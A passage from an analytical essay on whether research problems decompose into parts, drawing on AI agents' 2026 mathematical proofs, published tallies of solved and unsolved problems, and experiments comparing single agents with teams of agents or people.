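Visible parts are one thing that makes a problem look soluble in advance, though a problem can be soluble without having parts. A doctoral student needs work that can be finished in a few years, and a grant application usually has to set out stages. If a chemist can't think of a stage worth completing by itself, the project may never start, and historians will have no failure to count. Kuhn and Medawar weren't writing about decomposability, and because they argued from examples and experience, they don't show how many problems researchers pass over in this way.

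Mathematics is a good place to look for the missing problems, because mathematicians write down the ones they can't solve. A conjecture may stay on a list of open problems for a century. But mathematics may divide into parts more easily than other research. Simon's burglar could work on one dial at a time because each dial clicked when it was right. Mathematicians can now get a similar signal from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Lean can confirm the proof of a lemma, a smaller result on the way to a bigger one, before anyone has proved the rest. Biologists rarely get such clear confirmation partway through a project.

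### Who found the division

When people complete a project in parts, it matters where the parts came from. In September 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao started the Equational Theories Project, in which dozens of volunteers worked online with the help of computers. They studied operations that combine two things into one, as addition does, and the laws that such an operation might obey, such as *x* ∘ *y* = *y* ∘ *x*, where ∘ stands for the operation. There are 4,694 essentially different laws that use the operation at most four times. For each law, the volunteers asked whether every operation that obeys it must also obey each of the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. Simple methods answered most of them quickly, the last few took months, and the volunteers checked the answers with the proof assistant Lean.

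The project showed that a large group of people, many of them strangers, can do serious mathematics together. It is weak evidence about how often open problems divide, because Tao had chosen a question that already consisted of 22 million smaller ones. These were not quite independent, but in this case the links between them saved effort. If law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C, and nobody has to work on whether A implies C separately.

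Two projects from 2026 started with problems that other people had already divided into parts. In September the AI company Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote it in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. In October another company, Axiom Math, announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of agents had done the same for the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. The agents took 24 days and found some errors in it, most of them minor.

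This translation and repair work was impressive, but the agents knew from the start which lemmas would together prove the theorem. For Fermat's Last Theorem, mathematicians took about 350 years to learn that. The theorem says that *x*ⁿ + *y*ⁿ = *z*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that a solution would produce an elliptic curve, a type of equation, without a property that mathematicians suspected all such curves have. Andrew Wiles, partly with Richard Taylor, then proved by 1994 that the relevant curves do have it. Someone can now study Ribet's half without Wiles's, but no one in 1900 could have divided the problem this way between different people.

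The history of the classification of finite simple groups is more encouraging. In 1972, while the problem was still open, Daniel Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for finishing it, and mathematicians largely carried it out over the next decade. Experts announced the complete classification in 1983, although the proof of the quasithin case was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled that gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages. This is strong evidence that one open problem could be divided into parts, because Gorenstein proposed the division before the problem was solved. However, he already understood the problem well, since others had proved some of the hardest results. Nobody keeps a list of similar plans that stalled early, so this case doesn't show how often such plans succeed.

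### Ten thousand agents

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made one question about them a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven, and offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can when a smooth force acts on the fluid. The winning group had about 10,000 agents, so this might look like an extreme case of divided research.

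OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a different arrangement. The company divided its agents into groups and let them communicate only within their group. It asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, so they were making parallel attempts at the whole problem. After a while, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and wrote new prompts based on them. The group that succeeded had received this kind of guidance.

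Parallel attempts can help even with a problem that has no parts. If each attempt at the whole problem has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Copies of the same model probably make similar mistakes, so the real benefit would be smaller. That may be why OpenAI pushed the groups towards different approaches.

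OpenAI doesn't explain how the 10,000 agents in the winning group shared the work. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes, so they weren't working in isolation. They may have been proving separate lemmas, or trying to solve the whole problem and criticising one another's attempts, or doing some of both.

The work did produce one useful intermediate result. OpenAI had also given its agents some "easier" problems, including whether flows can break down under the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction that tends to smooth a fluid's motion. Nearly 100 agents found a breakdown in about 50 hours, which surprised the company. OpenAI then gave this solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and moved more agents over from the other Millennium problems. Mathematicians had long known that the two questions were related, but nobody knew that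 answering one would lead so quickly to the other. This is modest evidence that an open problem could be divided, but the agents took the steps in order, and such steps are less useful to a planner than parts that different teams can work on at the same time.

A month later OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that the company attributed most of the results to a single prompt given to a single agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result. So one of the largest batches of new mathematics ever released involved little division of labour. But a lone agent may still divide its problem into lemmas, as Wiles did during years of working mostly alone, so the number of workers doesn't show whether a problem had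 parts.

### Successes without failures

For most of these achievements, nobody published the failures. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Tao describing "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), an essay based on his public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, he complains that most of the evidence on what AI can do in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped, how much computing they used or how much of the solution was already in print.

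Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls AI's early successes in mathematics an "existence proof". They show that AI can make major contributions to the field, but not how often it does. Successes in dividing a problem likewise show that some problems can be divided, but not how common such problems are, since failed divisions may go unreported too.

Several groups have come close to choosing a list of problems in advance and reporting what happened to all of them. Some of the problems come from the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed more than a thousand. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, keeps a website that tracks which are still open.

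In December 2025 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities gave all 700 Erdős problems then listed as open to Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini model. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system's own checker rated 212 of the answers as promising. Human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of them: 137 were fundamentally wrong, 50 were correct answers to a misreading of the question, and only 13 solved the problem Erdős had meant to pose. Nine of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. The team had counted as many as nine new solutions before careful searching reduced the number to four. In early 2026, Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven built a database of language models' attempts at the Erdős problems, in which the success rate was 1 to 2%.

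Other groups tested later models on harder or more carefully controlled problems. First Proof, a project run by academic mathematicians, uses research problems that its contributors have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) presents a benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures that Bloom worked on with Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Bloom picked the most interesting and difficult conjectures from 652 problems that were still open. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof that Lean would accept.

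| Problems | Solver and date | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **700 Erdős problems listed as open** | Google's Aletheia, December 2025 | 13, including 9 with earlier solutions | 1.9% |
| **10 solved but unpublished problems** | Four systems combined, May–June 2026 | 7 | 70% |
| **68 hard Erdős conjectures, open in August 2026** | GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 3% |
| **About 4,000 open problems that OpenAI gave its model** | Internal OpenAI model, October 2026 | 372, about 234 of them in full | 9% |

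The differences between the rows come from the problems as well as the models. First Proof's 70% is high partly because people had already solved every problem in at most eight pages. That limit guarantees a short proof and excludes long ones that need many lemmas. But the organisers had removed some easy problems after a trial in April, in which the models they tried solved none of the ten that remained. Bloom's selection also removed the easy cases that had made up many of AI's earlier successes on Erdős problems.

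Comparing models on the same problems is more informative. Four other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none of the 68 conjectures. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts and often more money, it solved five. They made at least two complete attempts at each of 56 others, 172 in all, without success. All these rates describe the models of their time, so the 1 to 2% from early 2026 is no guide to what the models of December 2026 can do.

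### From obscure problems to famous ones

An unsolved problem can be easy. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems Aletheia settled had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult. One was a variant of a question from a 2012 test for selecting China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already settled another, apparently without its authors realising. Someone had noticed these problems enough to write them down, but few people had paid attention to them since.

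The problems that mathematicians discuss most are at the other extreme. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four.

AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* gives an idea of how unusual this is. Using conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and data up to 2020, it estimated that half of all notable conjectures remain unsolved after about 100 years. At that rate, about two problems on a list of 100 would be solved every three years. AI Impacts warns that its sample contains only conjectures that people remember, which could distort the estimate. djbinder's ranking may be biased in a different way. Papers often mention a conjecture because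 much other work connects to it, so a famous problem may have more tools and partial results available than an obscure one.

Still, the count is a strong reason not to assume that unsolved problems are indivisible. The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem, was among those OpenAI's agents tried in early September before the company moved them to Navier–Stokes. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved it. Anyone who in October had classed problems as indivisible because attempts to solve them had failed would have misclassified this one.

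A solved problem may not have been divided into parts, either. Perhaps one good idea was enough, or one of many parallel attempts succeeded by luck. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the Erdős conjectures in only one of three attempts. If Adamczewski and Bloom had stopped after a failed attempt, both conjectures would have seemed out of reach.

So even a complete list of failures gives only half of the information the odds rule needs. Suppose that 30 of djbinder's 100 problems have separable parts. If solvers resolved 90% of these 30 and 7% of the other 70, they would resolve about 27 + 5 = 32 problems. If they resolved 32% of each group, they would also resolve about 10 + 22 = 32. The same total is therefore consistent with a filter that favours separable problems by a factor of 13 and with no filter at all.

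To distinguish the two, someone would have to sort the problems before anyone solved them. For each conjecture on a list like Bloom's, specialists could write down lemmas that would together be enough to prove or disprove it, or report that they couldn't think of any. A year later, they could compare how many of each sort had been solved. None of the lists above includes this information. Collecting it would cost little compared with the more than $220,000 of computing that Adamczewski and Bloom's extra attempts required.

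Specialists would sometimes be wrong about whether a problem can be solved in part. OpenAI's October release included a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spaced. These zeros lie in a strip between 0 and 1, and according to the hypothesis they are all on the line down the middle, at ½. Mathematicians could previously rule out zeros only in a thin sliver at each edge, which gets narrower further along the strip. OpenAI's model ruled out zeros above 7/8 and, by symmetry, below 1/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, thought nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without proving the whole hypothesis.

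### Solvers with more memory

Simon thought people would fail to understand systems without parts because human memory and computation are limited. AI agents have much more of both. While solving Navier–Stokes, OpenAI's agents produced about 130 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If that is roughly 100 billion words, a person reading eight hours a day would need more than 2,000 years to read them. If Simon was right about the obstacle, AI agents should now be solving problems without convenient parts too, and their solutions might look strange to people.

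So far, many of the new proofs seem to consist of recognisable pieces. For example, GPT-6 Astra settled a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different sum. The powers of two 1, 2, 4, 8 form such a set, and so do 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest member of a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that the largest member can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. Its proof first uses linear algebra to build square tables of numbers with certain properties, and then turns the tables into sets. A mathematician working on the second stage needs to know the properties of the tables but not how to build them.

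Another of its proofs is about colouring the points of a network so that no link joins two points of the same colour. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that a network could need infinitely many colours even if every finite piece came very close to needing only two. GPT-6 Astra proved that three colours are always enough if the pieces come close enough to needing only two. Roughly, the proof removes a few links at a time until two colours suffice for what is left. It then puts the links back in stages, using the third colour only in controlled places. The stages have to happen in order, but each depends on the next mainly through where the third colour goes.

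Pieces also recur across problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of replacing a geometric shape with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He found it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that he thought could hardly be more different. In First Proof's test, three of the four systems solved one problem by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem.

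OpenAI's result on Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions even uses other papers from the same release as components. The problem is whether an algorithm can decide, for any equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by adding and multiplying, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. Some hoped to extend that result to fractions by finding a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The new 62-page proof does without the formula and relies on two other results that the model proved. As with respiration, the solution bypassed an intermediate step that researchers had expected, although the formula may exist and X does not.

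These proofs are weaker evidence for decomposability than they look. Mathematicians write proofs as a series of lemmas, and models learned from those proofs, so some of the structure may come from that convention. Any proof consists of small steps, as does any efficient calculation. The parts of a proof also may not be parts of the problem, because one problem can have several different proofs. GPT-6 Astra proved one Erdős conjecture four times, and on a first inspection the proofs contained three distinct arguments. Lemmas are better evidence if their statements are short compared with their proofs, because others can then use them without following the proofs. The two papers behind the result on Hilbert's tenth problem seem to pass this test.

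Examples like these are also a selected sample, because they are proofs that experts managed to summarise, and a proof with no clear parts is hard to summarise. Referees in First Proof's test often complained that AI systems spelled out the routine steps and hurried past the most difficult ones, which makes it harder to tell how a proof works. Tao expects that a major result may soon have a computer-checked proof that no person understands well enough to explain. If that happens, more computing will have let people know that the result is true without giving them the understanding that Simon was writing about.

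Later accounts may make the proofs look more orderly than they were. Tao says mathematicians gradually replace the first proof of an important result with a better one, connect it to related results and put it into textbooks. Bloom has already recast the disproof of Erdős's first serious problem in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found more natural. This work is valuable, and the new structure may be a real feature of the problem. But a historian who relied on textbooks would find mostly problems with clear parts, including some that nobody solved in parts.

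The new AI solvers seem to use their extra computing for more than brute-force search. If they mainly searched through huge numbers of possibilities, we might expect unusually many counterexamples, since a single object can refute a conjecture and is often easy to check. djbinder found no such excess among the 300 most-mentioned problems. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues give a similar figure, 21%, for OpenAI's October release. These figures don't show whether the new solvers can now handle problems too interconnected for people.

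More memory and computation also can't help with problems that nobody has stated. Adamczewski and Bloom describe each of their 68 conjectures in a sentence or so. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds discovering the statements of crucial lemmas much harder than proving them. People wrote the questions on all of these lists, and they could write only about patterns they had noticed. A question about a system in which everything depends on everything else may have no short statement. If so, it would be missing both from people's own lists and from the lists they give to AI.

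## Experiments that compare divided and undivided work

A list of solved problems rarely shows what would have happened if the solvers had organised the work differently, because few tried both ways. Researchers can test this directly by giving the same tasks to single workers and to teams that share the work, then scoring every attempt, including the failures.

If the team does worse, the researchers still have to work out why. Suppose three people plan the seating for 120 wedding guests, and their plan is worse than one person's. The guests may have so many friendships and feuds that the task can't be divided. Or the planners may have divided it badly, perhaps by splitting the guest list alphabetically, which separated couples, when splitting it by family would have worked. Or they may have split it by family but spent too much of the evening on the phone coordinating with one another.

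Dividing the work differently helps only if the old division was bad, and faster communication or a longer evening helps only if coordination was the problem. In practice, indivisibility and coordination problems overlap, because planners whose guests have feuds across all three lists also need to make more calls. A loss is good evidence that a task doesn't divide only if the loss persists after people have tried better divisions and better ways of communicating.

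### Judging an argument without reading the text

From 2018 to 2020 the research organisation Ought studied what it called factored cognition. It wanted to know when a group can complete a complex mental task if each member sees only a small part of it. The participants were all human, though *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation* explains that the aim was to learn about proposed methods for making AI safe. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes an experiment with reviews by the film critic Roger Ebert.

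An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert built an argument for the claim out of smaller claims, each backed by short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw only one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. If the judges' combined estimate for any step was too low, the claim counted as false.

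Ought collected 2,722 judgments on three versions of the task.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The claim alone** | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| **The claim and quotations** | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| **One step of a longer argument** | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought chose the cut-offs for each row after seeing the results, so that few false claims would be accepted. Different cut-offs reduced the 69% to 55%, and rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time. So the judges could tell some good arguments from bad ones, but not reliably. Ought also had no group of similar judges who read whole reviews. The experts who did read them supplied the correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much better the judges would have done with the undivided task.

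Some of the mistakes do look like signs that the work can't be divided. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and quotations calling the characters "kids" and "brats" seemed to support it. Remarks scattered through the review showed that the reviewer meant immature adults, but no short quotation made this clear. In another review, a paragraph showed that the critic liked the film, although no single sentence did. But a judge who saw the whole paragraph might have understood this, so perhaps the pieces were just too small.

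Bad division and poor communication also played a part. Ought examined 12 cases in which judges rejected a true claim. In eight of them, mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to the rejection. The experts who wrote rebuttals could use only quotations, so they couldn't point out gaps in an argument. Judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, which is a serious problem when wrongly rejecting one step means rejecting the whole argument. If judges have a 90% chance of accepting each sound step, independent of the other steps, they will accept only about 66% of sound four-step arguments (0.9⁴). Ought expected simpler steps and larger arguments to help, but hadn't tested this.

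### One agent or several

AI agents make such experiments easier because researchers can repeat a task many times and change only how the agents are organised. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 configurations, combining nine models, six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and five arrangements of agents. One arrangement was a single agent, and the other four were teams whose agents worked separately and had their answers merged, debated with one another, reported to a coordinating agent, or both debated and reported to a coordinator. Kim and colleagues gave each arrangement about the same total budget, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per trial.

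The last two columns of the table give changes relative to the single agent's score. An 81% gain in finance, for example, means the score rose from 35% to 63%.

| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Financial analysis** | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| **Web research** | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| **Office tasks** | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| **Command-line computing** | 34% | +2% | −19% |
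| **Repairing software** | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| **Planning in Minecraft** | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Averaged over all six benchmarks, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, so being in a team was neither good nor bad in itself.

Kim and colleagues attribute the finance result to the structure of the tasks, in which one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. But the finance score rose by 57% even when the agents worked separately, a setup meant to isolate the benefit of parallel attempts. Up to about 70% of the best team's gain may therefore have come from several agents attempting the same question rather than from dividing it.

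The planning tasks come from PlanCraft, a benchmark based on the game Minecraft, and each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks on a grid and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. This was a bad division because it treated the recipe and the inventory as separate parts of the task when they weren't.

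Coordination also took many turns. Across all the benchmarks, the most elaborate kind of team averaged 44 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent. If each spread 4,800 tokens evenly over its turns, the team had about 110 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670. A larger token budget might have reduced the team's losses. So although PlanCraft is the study's main example of a task that doesn't divide, we can't tell how much of the losses there came from the task itself.

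A team of agents can also do worse than a single agent on a task that divides. Kim and colleagues describe software repair as decomposable, yet all four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent. They found that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. This was their best-supported statistical result. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind those of December 2026, so single agents probably now pass that threshold on more of these tasks.

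The study is less informative about which tasks can be divided. Kim and colleagues scored each benchmark for complexity, including how much later steps depend on earlier ones, but finance and PlanCraft got almost the same score (0.41 and 0.42). They attributed the opposite results to decomposability after examining what the agents had done. Their explanation is plausible, but, like the lists of open mathematical problems, it isn't based on a rating of divisibility made in advance.

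### Later comparisons

Research from 2026 mostly agrees that teams of agents have no general advantage. *PACE* (2026), which pools results from many studies, found that teams beat one agent answering once in 37% of 358 comparisons, and beat repeated samples from one agent in 24% of 360. About half of the first set came from a single study, and counting each study equally made the teams' average deficit smaller. Some of the teams also debated instead of dividing the work, so the averages reflect teams in general more than decomposition. *PACE* found gains in four situations, including work that splits into parallel parts, for which its example was Kim and colleagues' finance tasks.

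*Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a planner, an executor and a critic. With the same number of calls to the model, the team did no better. Even with two to three times as much computing, it only tied, so a shortage of computing is less likely to explain the result. But the team used the same three roles for every type of task, so a division better suited to each task might still have helped.

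The length of the task matters as well. Suppose a single agent has a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake on its first step, 0.2% on its second, and so on, because it has more and more earlier work to keep track of. A team gives every five steps to a fresh agent, which starts again at 0.1%, but each handover fails 4% of the time. Their chances of finishing without a mistake are:

| Steps in the task | Single agent | Team |
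|---|---|---|
| **10** | 95% | 93% |
| **20** | 81% | 83% |
| **40** | 44% | 67% |

In this invented example, an experimenter who tried only ten-step tasks would conclude that dividing the work hurts. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) models the same trade-off and applies the model to reconciling financial ledgers, where some entries depend on much earlier ones. To measure how much a handover hurts performance, it compares runs in which an agent continued with matched runs in which another took over. This identifies the harm from coordination better than comparing final scores does, because it measures that harm separately. The paper then predicts how long a task must be before dividing it into five-step pieces gives better results than leaving it whole. This suggests that worse results from dividing three-step jobs in Minecraft are a poor guide to research that takes weeks.

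Dividing the work seems to help most when a computer can check each part. *WybeCoder* (2026) describes a system that writes programs along with proofs that they are correct, and divides each job into subgoals. In one test, continuing the same attempt was better than starting a separate one until the attempt had used about 1,200 model calls. For agents that worked through the job in sequence, the switch came at about 22 calls.

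Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem is a larger example. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) says that the proof suits a team because people can split it up, but agents must coordinate to build on one another's work and avoid repeating it. The computer-checked proof was published in September, but early attempts at it failed because agents lost track of the state of the project. Anthropic then moved the agents to Prove2Me, a platform that records how each statement depends on smaller ones and which of these are ready to prove. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* adds that plain-language descriptions helped agents find and reuse results.

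The early failures on Fermat's Last Theorem are an unusually clear case of poor coordination, because a team succeeded at the same task once it had better records. Someone who saw only the failures might have concluded that the proof couldn't be divided among agents.

In November, Martin and colleagues repeated the job with 1,000 agents and more general tools. One agent led, and the others used a shared database to claim tasks and exchange notes. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as before. Earlier, when agents shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents had to stop or restart because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power.

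The savings don't show how much the new organisation helped. The agents had a newer model, 47 lemmas from the September proof and a list of 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. They still had to divide those statements further, but as in September, they didn't have to find the main stages themselves.

### Dividing by what people can see

People who divide a task themselves may not choose a division that suits it. In *Object Salience in the Division of Labor*, Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien (2015) asked students to plan and build models from Meccano, a construction toy of metal strips, plates, nuts and bolts. Sixteen groups of four had five minutes to plan each model and 45 minutes to build it. Another 16 students, working alone, planned how a team should divide the work but built nothing.

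One model consisted largely of separate pieces that the builders joined near the end. With enough helpers, people could complete its 21 steps in 11 rounds by doing several steps at once. The other model had 20 steps, but most depended on earlier ones, so it needed 18 rounds. Builders could divide the work on either model by object, with each person making a different piece. They could also divide it by activity, for example with one person finding parts, another holding them and a third fastening them.

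Dividing by object made more sense for the first model, but the groups preferred it for both. On average, they identified 3.8 objects and 0.6 activities as separate jobs. Even for the model with few separate pieces, they identified 3.3 objects and 1.0 activities. Students planning alone were more flexible with that model, identifying 1.7 objects and 1.2 activities. Raveendran and colleagues suggest that objects are easier to picture and discuss, which would matter more in a group.

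The preference for dividing work by object seems to have slowed the groups down. The four groups that planned to build the less divisible model purely by object had an average of eight steps left when time ran out, compared with 4.7 for the 12 groups that included some division by activity. The groups chose their own plans, so the 12 may simply have been better builders, and four groups is a small sample. Still, the difference suggests that the four divided the work badly, because all the groups were building the same model and could have divided it another way.

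In a follow-up, students planning alone first read a one-line description of each activity. This led them to focus on activities for both models, so the original choices depended partly on what students had noticed. In the main experiment, every group began planning its second model by trying to keep the same people working together. A research institute might likewise divide a new problem among its existing departments, whether or not the problem has matching parts.

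The students' preference for objects resembles Simon's example, in which people notice a cell's organelles like raisins in a cake. This preference could lead people to divide a task by its visible parts when that doesn't work, and to miss a division that would. Both mistakes can make divided work fail, so Raveendran and colleagues give some reason to think that people underestimate how many tasks can be divided. If they do, the record of successful divisions overstates how common such tasks are by less than it seems to. But the experiment compares ways of dividing the work of building a toy, and no student built one alone, so it can't show whether a single builder would have done better than a team.

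### Tasks with an answer waiting

Even when an experiment counts every failure, its results depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Kim and colleagues chose tasks in which later actions depend on earlier observations and agents have to look for information. This excluded some of the easiest work to divide, such as answering 1,000 unrelated questions. But they also required each task to be self-contained and to have an outcome they could score, which favours work in which someone has already decided what counts as finished.

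In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much an automatic score can miss. It used AI-written repairs from SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that Kim and colleagues used, where automatic tests check whether each repair fixes a reported problem. METR asked four maintainers, people who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review 296 AI repairs covering 95 problems without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

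The maintainers also reviewed 47 human repairs that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers' approval rate for AI repairs was about 24 percentage points below the automatic score. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs didn't properly fix the problem or broke other code, while others were poorly written or ignored the project's standards.

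This gap isn't a fixed limit on what AI can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and human programmers usually revise their work after feedback, which the agents had no chance to do. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. An earlier version of the research, METR's *Research Update* (2025), covered only 18 tasks, and METR's own staff reviewed the work. Those tasks were also much larger, with human solutions that changed more than 500 lines of code on average, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The two sets of results therefore aren't directly comparable.

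METR didn't compare teams with single agents, so its results don't show whether dividing the work widens the gap. Dividing the work might widen it if each agent makes its own part pass the tests and nobody checks how the parts fit together. A team with a good reviewer might narrow it. Kim and colleagues' software scores can't distinguish these possibilities, because they don't include a maintainer's judgement of the whole repair.

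The gap could be larger in research, where even the question may change. METR's maintainers at least knew what problem each repair was supposed to fix. Suppose someone in 1960 had written a benchmark that required biochemists to isolate X, the intermediate that was supposed to link respiration to ATP. Single researchers and teams would all have scored zero, and Mitchell would have got no credit for proposing that X didn't exist. A team that had divided the search for X among ten laboratories would also have had to abandon its plan once it accepted Mitchell's idea, and no benchmark with a fixed question would measure that setback.

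An experiment could allow for this by giving single agents and teams a broad topic and several weeks, and letting them change the question as they learn. Experts could then compare the finished work without knowing who had produced it. It would be slow and expensive, and would need many reviewers, because even the maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted.
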